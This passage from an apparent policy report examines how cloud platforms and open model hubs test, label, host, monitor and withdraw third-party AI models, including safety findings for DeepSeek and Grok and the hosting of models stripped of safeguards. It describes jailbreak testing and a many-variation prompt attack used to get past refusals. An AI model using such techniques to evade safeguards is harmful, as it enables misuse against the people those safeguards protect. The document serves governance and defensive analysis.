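The classes reflect who sells and supports a model, so they are a poor guide to how much it has been tested. Claude is in the unevaluated class, although Anthropic tests its models extensively before release. For Claude Mythos Preview, Microsoft refers customers to Anthropic's safety report, and Anthropic alone decides who gets access. The unevaluated class also includes Microsoft's own Phi models, which Microsoft has presumably tested as their developer. Meta and Mistral have models in both classes, so customers need to check the individual model, not just its developer.

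A model in the evaluated class may also have performed poorly in safety tests. Microsoft directly sells several models that were less safe than the others in its own tests, as the listings below show.

Microsoft's default filters probably don't cover Claude either, because customers use it through Anthropic's Messages interface instead of Microsoft's standard one.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and Microsoft had added it to its catalogue by 30 January, as Foley reported in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025).

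Microsoft wrote in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that the model had gone through red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), automated tests of its behaviour and security reviews. The announcement did not include the results. Filters were on by default, but customers could turn them off.

Ten days is enough time for automated tests and a focused attack by specialists, but it is a short time to learn how a new kind of model behaves in long conversations or when it controls other software. Without the results, a customer could not tell whether R1 had done well or had merely gone through the process.

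Microsoft was more open about the updated version, R1-0528. Its announcement said researchers had found that the model scored lower than others on safety, though in line with the original R1. Microsoft's model card, *DeepSeek R1 0528*, describes the model as "less aligned than other models", meaning it seems to have had less training to make its answers safe. The card also warns that the model's written reasoning may be more harmful than its final answer. An integrator that shows this reasoning to users, or stores it where staff can read it, needs to test it separately from the answer.

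The warning is useful but vague. A customer who read only that the model was "less aligned" would probably not have guessed how much more often it complied with malicious requests than American models did in CAISI's later tests.

Microsoft gave a similar warning about a later DeepSeek model in *DeepSeek-V3.1* (2025), citing both its own tests and outside research. It again recommended filters and further testing.

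### The Grok models

Microsoft began offering xAI's Grok 3 on 19 May 2025 with a free two-week preview, according to Sambasivam (2025) in *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry*. Microsoft was slower to offer the next version, Grok 4. xAI released it on 9 July without the safety report that developers of leading models usually publish, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

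A month later, The Verge reported that red-team findings on Grok 4 had been "ugly" and that Microsoft would offer it only to selected customers in a private preview. Çıtak relayed the report in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025) and contrasted this caution with how quickly Microsoft had listed earlier models. The findings did not become public at that point.

xAI published its own results on 20 August, six weeks after release. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers responses to harmful questions, malicious tasks carried out by agents, and attempts to hijack an agent through the tools it uses. xAI ran some of the tests with a refusal policy in the system prompt, so a host that leaves the policy out cannot rely on those results.

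Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Azure customers on 29 September, almost twelve weeks after xAI released it. Microsoft's announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, describes a month of joint work with xAI and "a suite of safety tests and compliance checks". It gives no safety results but refers readers to the model card.

Microsoft's model card, *Grok 4* (2025), was much less favorable than the announcement. Microsoft reported that the model was less aligned than its other direct models, more likely to produce harmful content, and worse on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. It also warned that Grok 4 might produce explicit content more readily than other models, and that its filters might not cover every kind of harm.

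The tests delayed Grok 4's general release and produced a warning, but Microsoft still included the model in the class it sells under its own terms. It is not publicly known how much Grok 4 improved between the private preview and the general release, or whether it had to meet a pass mark.

Microsoft reported similar findings for later Grok models. When it announced Grok 4.1 Fast, it warned of increased risks seen in safety testing. *grok-4.3*, Microsoft's card for a 2026 model, says the company's evaluations found the model "less safe" than others it sells directly, with higher risks of harmful content and successful jailbreaks.

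Microsoft also tightened its conditions. It had recommended that Grok 4 customers use both a safety message in the system prompt and its content filters. It requires both for Grok 4.3, and its *Grok-4.20 Reasoning* card has the same requirement. Microsoft adds that these safeguards will probably not remove all the risks. It does not explain in either card how it checks that customers comply.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 is now available via Microsoft Foundry* advertises Foundry as a place where customers can compare the model with others and test it on their own tasks.

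### Chinese models in 2026

Microsoft sells Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 directly, so the model is among those Microsoft says it has evaluated. But the "Safety evaluations" section of Microsoft's model card, *Kimi-K2.6*, reads "The provider has not supplied this information." The same sentence appears under known limitations and unsuitable uses. The card does include a long table of scores for coding, mathematics and vision.

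The version is dated 20 April 2026, and Microsoft last updated the card that month, so listing it probably took no more than ten days.

The card's one specific warning is that the model is more likely than usual to produce text, such as song lyrics, that Microsoft's filter for protected material would block. This suggests that someone at Microsoft tested the model. The card gives no findings on jailbreaks, self-harm or dangerous requests, so a customer cannot tell whether Microsoft tested for these and found nothing unusual, or did not test for them.

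Microsoft pointed customers to Foundry's built-in evaluations when it announced Kimi K2.6, and it mentioned built-in content safety and monitoring when it listed DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Model | Safety finding that Microsoft published | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | None at launch | On; customer can opt out |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Less aligned than other models | On; customer can opt out |
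| Grok 4 (September 2025) | Less aligned than other direct models | On; Microsoft says customers should use them |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (September 2025) | Less aligned than other models | On by default |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | More likely to reproduce protected material | On by default |
| Grok 4.3 (2026) | Less safe than other direct models | Required |

### The safety ranking

In June 2025 Microsoft added safety to the quality, cost and speed rankings that help Foundry customers choose a model. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said customers would be able to "just directly shop and understand" the models, according to a Financial Times article cited by Verdict (2025).

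The main ranking uses HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Liu describes the method in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (2025). Microsoft sends the requests to each model and calculates the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful responses ÷ harmful requests

A lower rate is better. The requests fall into three groups: standard harmful behaviour, harmful behaviour that depends on context, and copyright violations. Microsoft combines the three into one score and also ranks models on each separately. A chart plots safety against quality, so a customer can find, for example, the most capable model that meets a chosen safety level.

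A further ranking uses ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can recognise implicit hate speech about 13 minority groups. Another uses WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. Verdict named these two tests as the basis of the safety ranking, but Liu's account is more reliable on this point because it describes the version that Microsoft launched.

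A buyer could misread the rankings in several ways:

- A high WMDP score means that a model knows more dangerous material. On ToxiGen a high score is good.
- Recognising hate speech is different from refusing to write it. A model could top the ToxiGen ranking and still produce abuse on request.
- The combined score can hide what kind of harm a model allows. Suppose the three groups count equally. A model that fails on 4% of standard requests, 4% of contextual ones and 22% of copyright ones scores 10%. So does a model that fails on 14%, 14% and 2%. The first mostly copies text, while the second is much more willing to help a criminal.
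- Small differences may be due to chance. HarmBench has 100 contextual requests. A model that fails on five of them could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so it is not clearly safer than one that fails on eight.
- The ranking is relative. The top model is the safest of those Microsoft tested on these requests, which may still not be safe enough for a particular product.

HarmBench's seven subject areas include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. None of the seven specifically covers how a model responds to a suicidal or delusional user, so the ranking would be little help in choosing a model for the symptom app.

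Liu acknowledges many of these limits, noting that no single public benchmark covers every aspect of safety, that many are now too easy to separate good models from better ones, and that it is unclear what some of them measure. These caveats are hard to reconcile with Bird's promise that customers could simply shop by score. The ranking is a reasonable way to rule out the worst models, but it can't replace tests of the finished product.

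### What the terms ask of customers

For every model in Foundry, customers are responsible for obeying the law, reading the model's documentation, choosing a suitable model and adding appropriate safeguards. Microsoft's model cards mostly phrase testing as advice.

Some developers add their own binding conditions, which Microsoft collects in its model-specific terms. Customers who use an image model from Black Forest Labs must either filter for unlawful and infringing content or review the images before distributing them, and they must monitor their own users for abuse. A customer could meet these duties without first running a safety evaluation.

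Mistral's terms may even discourage testing, because they forbid customers to bypass moderation mechanisms or carry out "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing". Microsoft advises customers to evaluate the models they use and sells a tool that measures how easily an application can be jailbroken.

Mistral's ban appears in a clause about compromising the security or functioning of its products, so it may cover only attacks on the service itself. On that reading, a customer could still send harmful prompts and count the refusals. But the same clause bans bypassing moderation mechanisms, so a customer should get written permission before testing a Mistral model with jailbreaks.

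### The tools that Microsoft supplies

The main result of Foundry's automated safety evaluations is a defect rate, the share of an application's answers whose severity is above a threshold that the customer can adjust. The same answers can therefore produce very different rates. If 40 of an application's 500 answers are of low severity, 15 medium and 10 high, the defect rate is 13% when all three levels count, 5% when only medium and high count, and 2% when only high counts. A report that gives a defect rate without the threshold is hard to interpret.

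Microsoft acknowledges that the tool does not replace manual red teaming by people who know the application's subject and users. A hospital that built the symptom app would still need clinicians to judge whether its advice was dangerous.

Microsoft has also released ASSERT, an open-source framework that turns a written description of how an AI system should behave into repeatable tests, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). An integrator could start from a rule such as "tell anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance" and rerun the resulting tests after every model update.

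### Frontier safety frameworks and hosted models

Large AI companies have published frameworks for handling their models' most dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A cloud company may host another developer's model with the same capabilities, so it matters whether the cloud company's framework covers that model.

Amazon's framework, published in February 2025, applied its commitments only to frontier models that Amazon develops. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes its Frontier Governance Framework in terms that leave it unclear whether models that Microsoft only hosts are included. The report presents the framework as a guide to tracking, assessing and reducing capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. An update early that year clarified how Microsoft tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control.

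Microsoft's revised Responsible AI Standard also leaves unclear how it applies to third-party models. One chapter covers the AI technology that Microsoft develops and deploys, including platforms such as Foundry. A new chapter covers its deployment of other companies' AI applications. A model from Moonshot or xAI is served on Microsoft's platform, but it is neither Microsoft's own technology nor a finished application.

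The 2026 report's examples of model testing are Microsoft's own models, and they show that Microsoft can do much more testing than it publishes for the third-party models it hosts. Microsoft first tested its image generator MAI-Image-1 without filters and confirmed that it could produce some harmful images. It then switched the filters on, attacked the model with internal test sets and a public benchmark, and added detectors for the cases that got through. A separate child safety review led it to tighten a filter even though this blocked some harmless images. For the next version, people examined more than 2,000 generated images by hand.

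Microsoft may well do some of this for the models it sells directly. Its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. It does not report how many of these involved hosted models.

The gap matters most for models whose developers publish little about dangerous capabilities. If a host's framework doesn't cover such a model, the host has made no public promise to test it before listing, or to withhold it if the results are bad. A host could close the gap by applying its own thresholds to every model it runs, using results from CAISI or UK AISI where they exist.

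### Other clouds and resellers

A popular open-weight model soon becomes available from many companies. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon Bedrock, were offering DeepSeek's latest model in November 2026. The American resellers Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks also serve Chinese models.

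Cloud catalogues can differ in what they leave to the customer. When Amazon added DeepSeek R1 to Bedrock in early 2025, Amazon's content filters, called Guardrails, applied only if the customer set them up. On Foundry, Microsoft's filters were on unless the customer turned them off. A company that moved an R1 application from Foundry to Bedrock without setting up Guardrails would have lost its content filters.

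A model can also pass through two hosts before it reaches the customer. Microsoft lists open models from Fireworks in its Foundry catalogue but classes them as products it has not evaluated. A customer would have to ask Fireworks what it tested, then ask the model's developer about anything Fireworks did not cover.

All 16 companies could rely on one good evaluation of the unfiltered weights for dangerous capabilities, but each would still have to test how its own version responds to harmful requests.

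Commercial agreements could help with safety testing. Bresnick reports that Moonshot requires companies with more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate with it before they serve Kimi K3. A reseller could use those negotiations to ask for safety test results, and Moonshot could ask the reseller to test what it serves.

### Whether a listing is an endorsement

Customers have some reason to treat a listing as a sign of approval. Microsoft describes its direct models as "secure and managed by Microsoft" and most of its outside suppliers as trusted organisations. In its article on securing models, it counts itself among the "trusted intermediaries" that customers can rely on for part of their confidence in a model. A buyer who sees this language in the catalogue may never read in the technical note that Microsoft has not evaluated most of the models there.

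Microsoft says that every model behaves differently, so customers have to test each one as part of a complete system. This is correct for product testing, since one customer may use a model to sort invoices and another to talk to patients.

The argument for leaving tests to customers is weaker when every customer would get the same result. How often a common jailbreak works on a model with the default filters on does not depend on the customer's business. It makes little sense for a thousand customers to each measure this, and many small companies will not measure it at all.

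Cost is not a strong objection to a basic test either. The 2.2 million answers from a long test of the whole catalogue would cost roughly $4,300 to generate, assuming 500 tokens an answer and the $4 per million output tokens that Microsoft charges for Kimi K2.6. Paying staff to review flagged answers would be the main expense. If the grader flagged 2.9% of the answers, as in the example in the previous section, staff would have about 63,000 to read, which would take one person nearly four years at nine an hour.

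This estimate covers only one kind of harm in one language, and setting up the less popular models would add to it. The total would still be modest for a company of Microsoft's size, and testing only the most used models would cost far less.

A better reason for caution is that a published pass could mislead customers more than no result at all, because some would take it as proof that their product was safe. Microsoft's warnings about Grok avoid this problem, because customers who read that a model is less safe than the alternatives have a reason to test more. The warnings are also more credible than Microsoft's general statements about rigorous evaluation, because they are commercially awkward for the company.

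Microsoft could make its other cards equally useful by giving the date, configuration and result of each safety test it ran, and by stating when it ran none. The blank entry for Kimi K2.6 shows only that Moonshot sent nothing, even though Microsoft sells the model.

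## How open model hubs decide what to host

Open hubs publish most models without testing how they behave. Apart from automated checks such as malware scans, a hub usually examines a model only after someone complains about it.

The main obstacle to testing everything is staff time. Suppose Hugging Face sent 300 harmful requests to each of its roughly 2,500 new models a day, and an automated grader flagged 2.9% of the answers, as in the earlier example. Staff would have about 21,750 answers to read every day. At nine answers an hour, this would take about 300 full-time reviewers, not counting the work of testing the 3 million models already on the site. Many uploads don't generate text, so the real figure would be lower, but image and audio models need their own tests.

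### Content rules, labels and reports

Hugging Face relies mainly on a content policy dated April 2025 to decide what to host. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, recorded the policy as still in place in October 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*). The policy bans any sexual content involving minors and sexual content "created without explicit consent" (ConductAtlas, *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*). It also bans content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code (ConductAtlas, *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*).

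One clause comes close to requiring uploaders to test their models. Before uploading a model, they must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels the clause as a rule for Australian users, so it may not apply elsewhere.

If users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers four responses:

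- showing the model less prominently in feeds and in its list of trending models
- asking the uploader to make the model private
- gating it, which means that people must meet conditions before they can download the files
- disabling access.

Users can also propose a "not for all audiences" label. It appears only if the uploader accepts it, and visitors can click past the warning it produces.

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model through the button on its page opens a public discussion. This suits licence disputes, but it may deter a woman from reporting a model made to produce nude images of her, and it draws attention to the model.

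The table compares these rules with those of Civitai, which specialises in image and video models, and GitHub, which mainly hosts software code but also many AI tools.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | Bans sexual content made without consent | Since May 2025, bans all models and images of real people, sexual or not | Bans tools that promote or support making sexual images without consent |
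| Hacking | Bans content designed for unauthorised access or that attempts to generate malicious code | Seldom relevant to image models | Bans direct support for attacks; allows security research, including working exploits |
| Steps short of removal | Lower ranking, private status, gating | Has cut payments for some content and made it harder to find | Usually requires users to log in |

GitHub explains most clearly how it judges a tool. Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, staff may consider how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation says, which sites it links to and what kind of help its maintainers give users, all of which they can check without running the tool.

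Hugging Face's ban on malicious code is hard to apply. Read literally, it could cover any coding model that will write malware when asked, including many ordinary ones. A narrower reading covers only models designed to write malware, and the best evidence of that is usually how the uploader advertises the model.

### Why rules for posts fit models badly

Platform regulation scholars Gorwa and Veale examined incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai in a paper released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024. They argue that AI models are among the hardest things for a platform to govern, because a model can both contain content and be an open-ended tool.

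A model trained on photographs of an actress contains her likeness in some form, as a post might, but it can also generate any number of new images. A moderator can look at a post to decide whether it breaks the rules, but for a model has only a file of numbers and the uploader's description. The harmful image appears later, often on someone else's computer. Banning every model that can produce a forbidden image would remove most general image generators, while banning only forbidden images already on the site would remove almost no models.

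In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face made consent a core value of its rules and said it would leave users and uploaders to settle conflicts themselves where possible.

An early case suggests that hubs' decisions can be inconsistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that Hugging Face had taken down several singing models that imitated the Chinese president's voice. A co-founder who removed one of them cited a ban on political uses in the underlying software's terms and Hugging Face's rule against impersonation without consent. Similar models of President Biden's voice stayed up.

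Gorwa and Veale find that platforms have adopted licences, restrictions on access and use, automated moderation, and policies drafted in public. Gorwa and Veale consider these practices important but limited. For example, a licence can forbid harassment, but a hub cannot see whether the people who download a model comply.

### How many model cards describe risks

Model cards would help a hub decide which models to examine if uploaders filled them in, but most don't. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined the 456,545 models that were public and ready to use among all 700,072 repositories on Hugging Face in June 2024. About 15.9% of these models (roughly 72,600) had evaluation results from the developer, and 2.2% (roughly 10,000) had documentation of risks.

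The researchers then studied 7,902 models that had enough information for statistical analysis and met strict definitions of open source. After they adjusted for age, size, popularity, type of developer and other factors, models with evaluation results were much more likely to have a description of risks. Careful developers may simply do both, so this does not prove that running evaluations makes developers more open about risks.

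Of these models, 789 had entered Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models that ran from May 2023 to June 2024. Among these, however, models with higher scores were less likely to come with documentation of risks and limitations. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competition rewards accuracy over other qualities, and that a high score may lead developers and users to think a model needs no further checks. A hub therefore shouldn't treat a good ranking as a reason to skip checking a model.

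The study measured whether a card covered risks, but didn't check the card's accuracy. Its counts are also more than two years old, and the hub has since grown more than fourfold. More recent but narrower evidence comes from the campaign group AI Forensics, which in July 2026 audited nearly 500 Spaces, the apps on Hugging Face that visitors can use in a web browser. The audit looked for working safeguards instead of documents, and found evidence of output moderation in 3% of the apps.

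### Sexual images of real people

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user had uploaded more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of people in politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. The file names made the purpose clear, none of the tools had an age check, and all broke the ban on sexual content made without consent.

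Hugging Face already knew about the problem. Transformer and 404 Media had found hundreds of similar tools in 2025, and the company had removed some of them. A year later, most of the uploaders Transformer had identified still appeared to have accounts, though some or all of their files were gone. Hugging Face did not answer Transformer's request for comment before publication.

A month later, AI Forensics published its audit, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Its researchers had also set up their own image-editing apps on the site, without advertising them for sexual use, and recorded what visitors requested. Of the requests, 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

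The audit prompted official complaints. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She repeated AI Forensics' finding that seven of nine highly ranked image editors undressed a clothed woman in response to a six-word prompt. She also asked how apps were reviewed before publication and how many the company had removed. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the company to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service for illegal online content.

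Hassan's letter cites two replies Hugging Face gave to WIRED. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

The second reply is plausible, because uploaders write the code for their own apps and a single filter might not work with all of them. But a hub can catch the worst cases with much less than a universal filter. AI Forensics tested the nine leading image editors with one short prompt. Hugging Face could run the same test on its most popular editors every week and take down those that fail. Since December, the EU's ban on such systems has given Hugging Face a stronger reason to do so.

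### Models without safeguards

The second dispute concerned language models. Stokel-Walker reported in November that in July Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, about 0.2% of the models on the site. Many were still there in November.

In early October, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader still offered other models described as unrestricted, one of them behind a gate that asked users to accept conditions. Other uploaders' models marketed for attacks also stayed up, including one whose creators claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

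There are reasonable arguments for hosting models without safeguards. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Researchers use these models to study how refusals work and how easily they fail, and security staff need models that will analyse malware or write a test exploit without refusing. GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* similarly argues that publishing code for vulnerability research has educational value and benefits the security community overall. GitHub restricts such material only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, usually by requiring a login, and makes the restriction temporary where feasible.

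Supporters can also argue that removal achieves little because copies spread. When Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, its users organised to save them. Within about two months, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found thousands on Hugging Face.

The case against hosting models with their safeguards removed is mostly that it makes them easy for many people to get. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing the resulting models without restriction on a mass scale is different. One removal described earlier cost about $1,200. A criminal gang can afford that, but many less committed people would not spend the money or learn the method, and a free download means they don't have to do either.

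Civitai's models spread to another large hub that accepted them, so their spread is weaker evidence for hosting than it appears. If both hubs had refused them, some copies would have survived on smaller sites, which have fewer visitors and less convenient search.

Hugging Face's policy bans content designed for unauthorised access, which largely settles whether it should host models advertised for attacks. The policy doesn't settle what to do with a model that has no safeguards and no stated purpose. A reasonable answer would depend on what the original model can do. A small model that will discuss anything offers little beyond what a search engine does, while an unrestricted version of a model that can exploit browser flaws gives an attacker real help. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

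### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai was once the main source of models for making deepfakes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of data from Civitai and Hugging Face, identified almost 35,000 downloadable models that imitated identifiable people, most of them hosted on Civitai. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

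Payment companies forced the largest changes. Under pressure from them, Civitai first banned depictions of self-harm, incest and some fetishes. It also stopped uploaders earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site still lost its card processor in May 2025 and announced that it would pause card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

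On 22 May 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. *Policy Update*, its notice to users, said the site had to make the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment partners. The ban covers both celebrities and private individuals, even when the images are not sexual. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same kind of pressure. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described those restrictions as temporary.

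Payment companies can act within days and need not prove that anything is illegal. They also have little reason to separate harmless models from abusive ones, and so Civitai's ban removed both. But they lose their influence over a site that can operate without them. In October 2025, Civitai turned its version without adult content into a separate site that accepts cards (Civitai, 2025). According to *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a page by its competitor Sogni, Civitai moved its full catalogue and adult content in April 2026 to another site that takes only cryptocurrency.

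### NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face

NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, so it has not yet changed who is responsible for the hub.

Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and that users would not need NVIDIA's chips. He also wrote that NVIDIA could help improve safety and model evaluation on the hub, but gave no details, budget or date. The announcement does not mention the content policy.

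If NVIDIA bought Hugging Face, cost would be a weaker excuse for not reviewing flagged answers. The 300 people needed to read them would cost $18 million a year, at $60,000 each. That is nearly a fifth of Hugging Face's annualized revenue, which recently passed $100 million, but a small sum for NVIDIA. The purchase would also create a conflict of interest, because NVIDIA would set the rules for its competitors' models as well as its own. It has published more than 500 models on the hub, more than any other contributor by its own account. It could reduce the conflict by publishing its removal criteria and letting outsiders test its models on the same terms as its competitors' models.

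### A workable order of review

A hub can find most of the models that deserve attention without testing all 3 million. Download counts are a poor way to choose which models to check first, because the deepfake models in a 2025 study averaged only about 430 downloads each. Reports and a model's advertised purpose are better, since staff can check them quickly by reading the model's page.

| Order | Models | Rough number | Review |
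|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported by users or authorities | Varies | Read the page; remove clear breaches |
| 2 | Advertised for a banned purpose, or labelled as having no safeguards | 11,500 | Read the page; remove clear breaches |
| 3 | Versions without safeguards of highly capable models | 325 of the 11,500 | Short test; then gate or remove |
| 4 | Most downloaded | 200 | Long test of behaviour |

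Reports come first partly because the EU's Digital Services Act can make a hub liable if it ignores a clear report of illegal content. The figure of 11,500 is the sum of the 6,500 models labelled as lacking safeguards and the 5,000 that users moved from Civitai. It is a rough estimate because Hugging Face may have removed some of these models, and other harmful models have no label that identifies them. The figure of 325 is based on the assumption that one in 20 of the 6,500 models without safeguards descends from a highly capable original. A hub could use evaluations from CAISI and UK AISI to decide which originals count as highly capable.

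Together these steps cover about 11,700 models, or 0.4% of the hub. At five minutes a page, a team of 12 could read the 11,500 pages in two weeks. If the same share of new uploads needs reading, that would add about ten pages a day. The long test of the 200 most downloaded models would produce around 6,600 flagged answers, which would take one person about four months to review. Some of the 200 don't generate text, so there would be fewer flagged answers than this.

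Uploaders may stop using revealing labels once a hub starts to act on them. The hub could therefore send 30 harmful requests to every new model derived from the most capable originals, whether or not it is labelled. Thirty requests are too few to measure a low failure rate, but enough to tell a model that refuses nearly everything from one that refuses almost nothing. The whole Qwen family, most of which is much less capable than those originals, gains about 200 derived models a day. Testing all of them would take 6,000 answers, which would cost about $12 to generate at the price Microsoft charges for Kimi K2.6. Loading 200 different models would cost considerably more.

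## Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal after listing

Some failures, such as a new jailbreak or a customer using the model to plan attacks, appear only after a host has listed a model. How quickly the host finds out depends on what it can see.

A download hub sees how often people download a model, what they write on its discussion page and what they report. If someone uses a downloaded copy for fraud, the hub learns of it only if a victim, a researcher or the police tell it. A company that runs the model for users can also read the prompts and block the account that sent them. *Beyond Training* points out that blocking still works after someone has fine-tuned a model to stop refusing harmful requests, because the control is outside the model.

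### How three clouds look for abuse

*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, reports that Google logs all prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models, whatever the developer's own retention rules. That figure was out of date by then. On 27 May, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* let Google keep this data for up to 60 days, but the 30 July version cut the limit to 30 days.

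Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* lists the currently designated models, including all versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and four OpenAI model families. A customer can avoid the logging if the developer offers zero data retention for the model and approves the customer's project, so the developer's rules matter more than *Beyond Training* suggests. The addendum overrides any earlier choice the customer made about its data. Partners that resell these models must generally impose equivalent terms on their own customers.

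For most other models, Google logs only flagged prompts. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default, so this logging probably misses many of Google's larger customers.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stores prompts for fewer models. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists only OpenAI's closed models and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, excludes OpenAI's open-weight models, and does not mention DeepSeek or Moonshot. AWS therefore seems to keep the least evidence of misuse for open-weight models, whose safeguards are often the weakest.

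Microsoft checks prompts and answers in real time for the models it sells directly, and also looks for patterns of abuse. For Claude in Foundry, however, Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts, while Microsoft manages identity and billing, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn. Microsoft can presumably cut off an abusive Claude customer, but may depend on Anthropic to identify one.

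| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft, models sold directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers storage or review | Any use of Fable 5 or 5.1; flagged use of OpenAI's closed models | Any use of designated models; flagged use of others | Signs of abuse |
| Longest normal storage | 30 days | 30 days for designated models; 90 days for others | Varies with the service |
| Human review | AWS staff may review flagged Fable traffic | Google staff may review flagged prompts | Microsoft staff, unless it approves an exemption |
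| Possible penalty | Suspension | Suspension or termination | Suspension or termination |

Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate for customers exempt from human review. AWS emails questions to customers it suspects of misuse and may suspend those that do not reply.

### The privacy objection

Many regulated companies chose Bedrock because AWS had promised that model developers would never see their prompts. When AWS listed Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it required customers to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs, keep them for 30 days and have people review them. AWS acknowledged that the data would leave its security boundary.

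Securosis, a security research firm, objected that this removed the main reason to use Bedrock. Customers would have to revise their data-protection agreements, and AWS had given their security teams no warning. A single command could change the setting for a whole account. Securosis also worried that American authorities could demand the data from Anthropic, but AWS is also an American company, so this adds less risk than it seems.

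Microsoft had similar doubts. *What Made Microsoft Restrict Claude Fable 5 For Its Own Employees?* (2026) cites a report by The Verge that the company sold Fable 5 to customers but left it out of its employees' internal version of GitHub Copilot while its lawyers studied the retention terms.

Anthropic replies in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In one technique, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 variations succeeds is 95% (1 − 0.99^300). If the system doesn't retain requests after answering them, the attack appears only as scattered refusals and perhaps one harmful answer.

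Anthropic adds that its staff cannot read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can see flagged content, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise.

This is a good argument for keeping prompts for a limited time, but a weaker one for sending them to the developer. AWS has since changed its policy. According to AWS's *Data retention*, its own staff now carry out the review that Anthropic requires, and Anthropic does not receive the content. Bedrock customers who refuse all retention cannot use Fable 5. Google Cloud still requires customers to enable sharing with Anthropic for Fable 5.

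How far privacy law allows this monitoring is also unsettled. *Beyond Training* compares the legal position of inspecting individual prompts to that of communications surveillance, and finds that what the law allows varies by country.

### Who must report an incident

If the reseller behind the symptom app learns that its quantised model has encouraged a suicidal user, it should save the conversation and the exact configuration, then check whether the full-precision version and Alibaba's original fail the same way. If Alibaba's original does, every other host needs to know.

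Under the AI Act, the reseller does not have to report the incident to an authority. Article 55 requires reports only from providers of models with systemic risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 73 will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death, to a national authority. If the app is high-risk, the integrator will have to report as its provider. The American state laws on frontier models put their reporting duties and deadlines on developers.

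A host's own reporting duties come mainly from laws that are not specific to AI:

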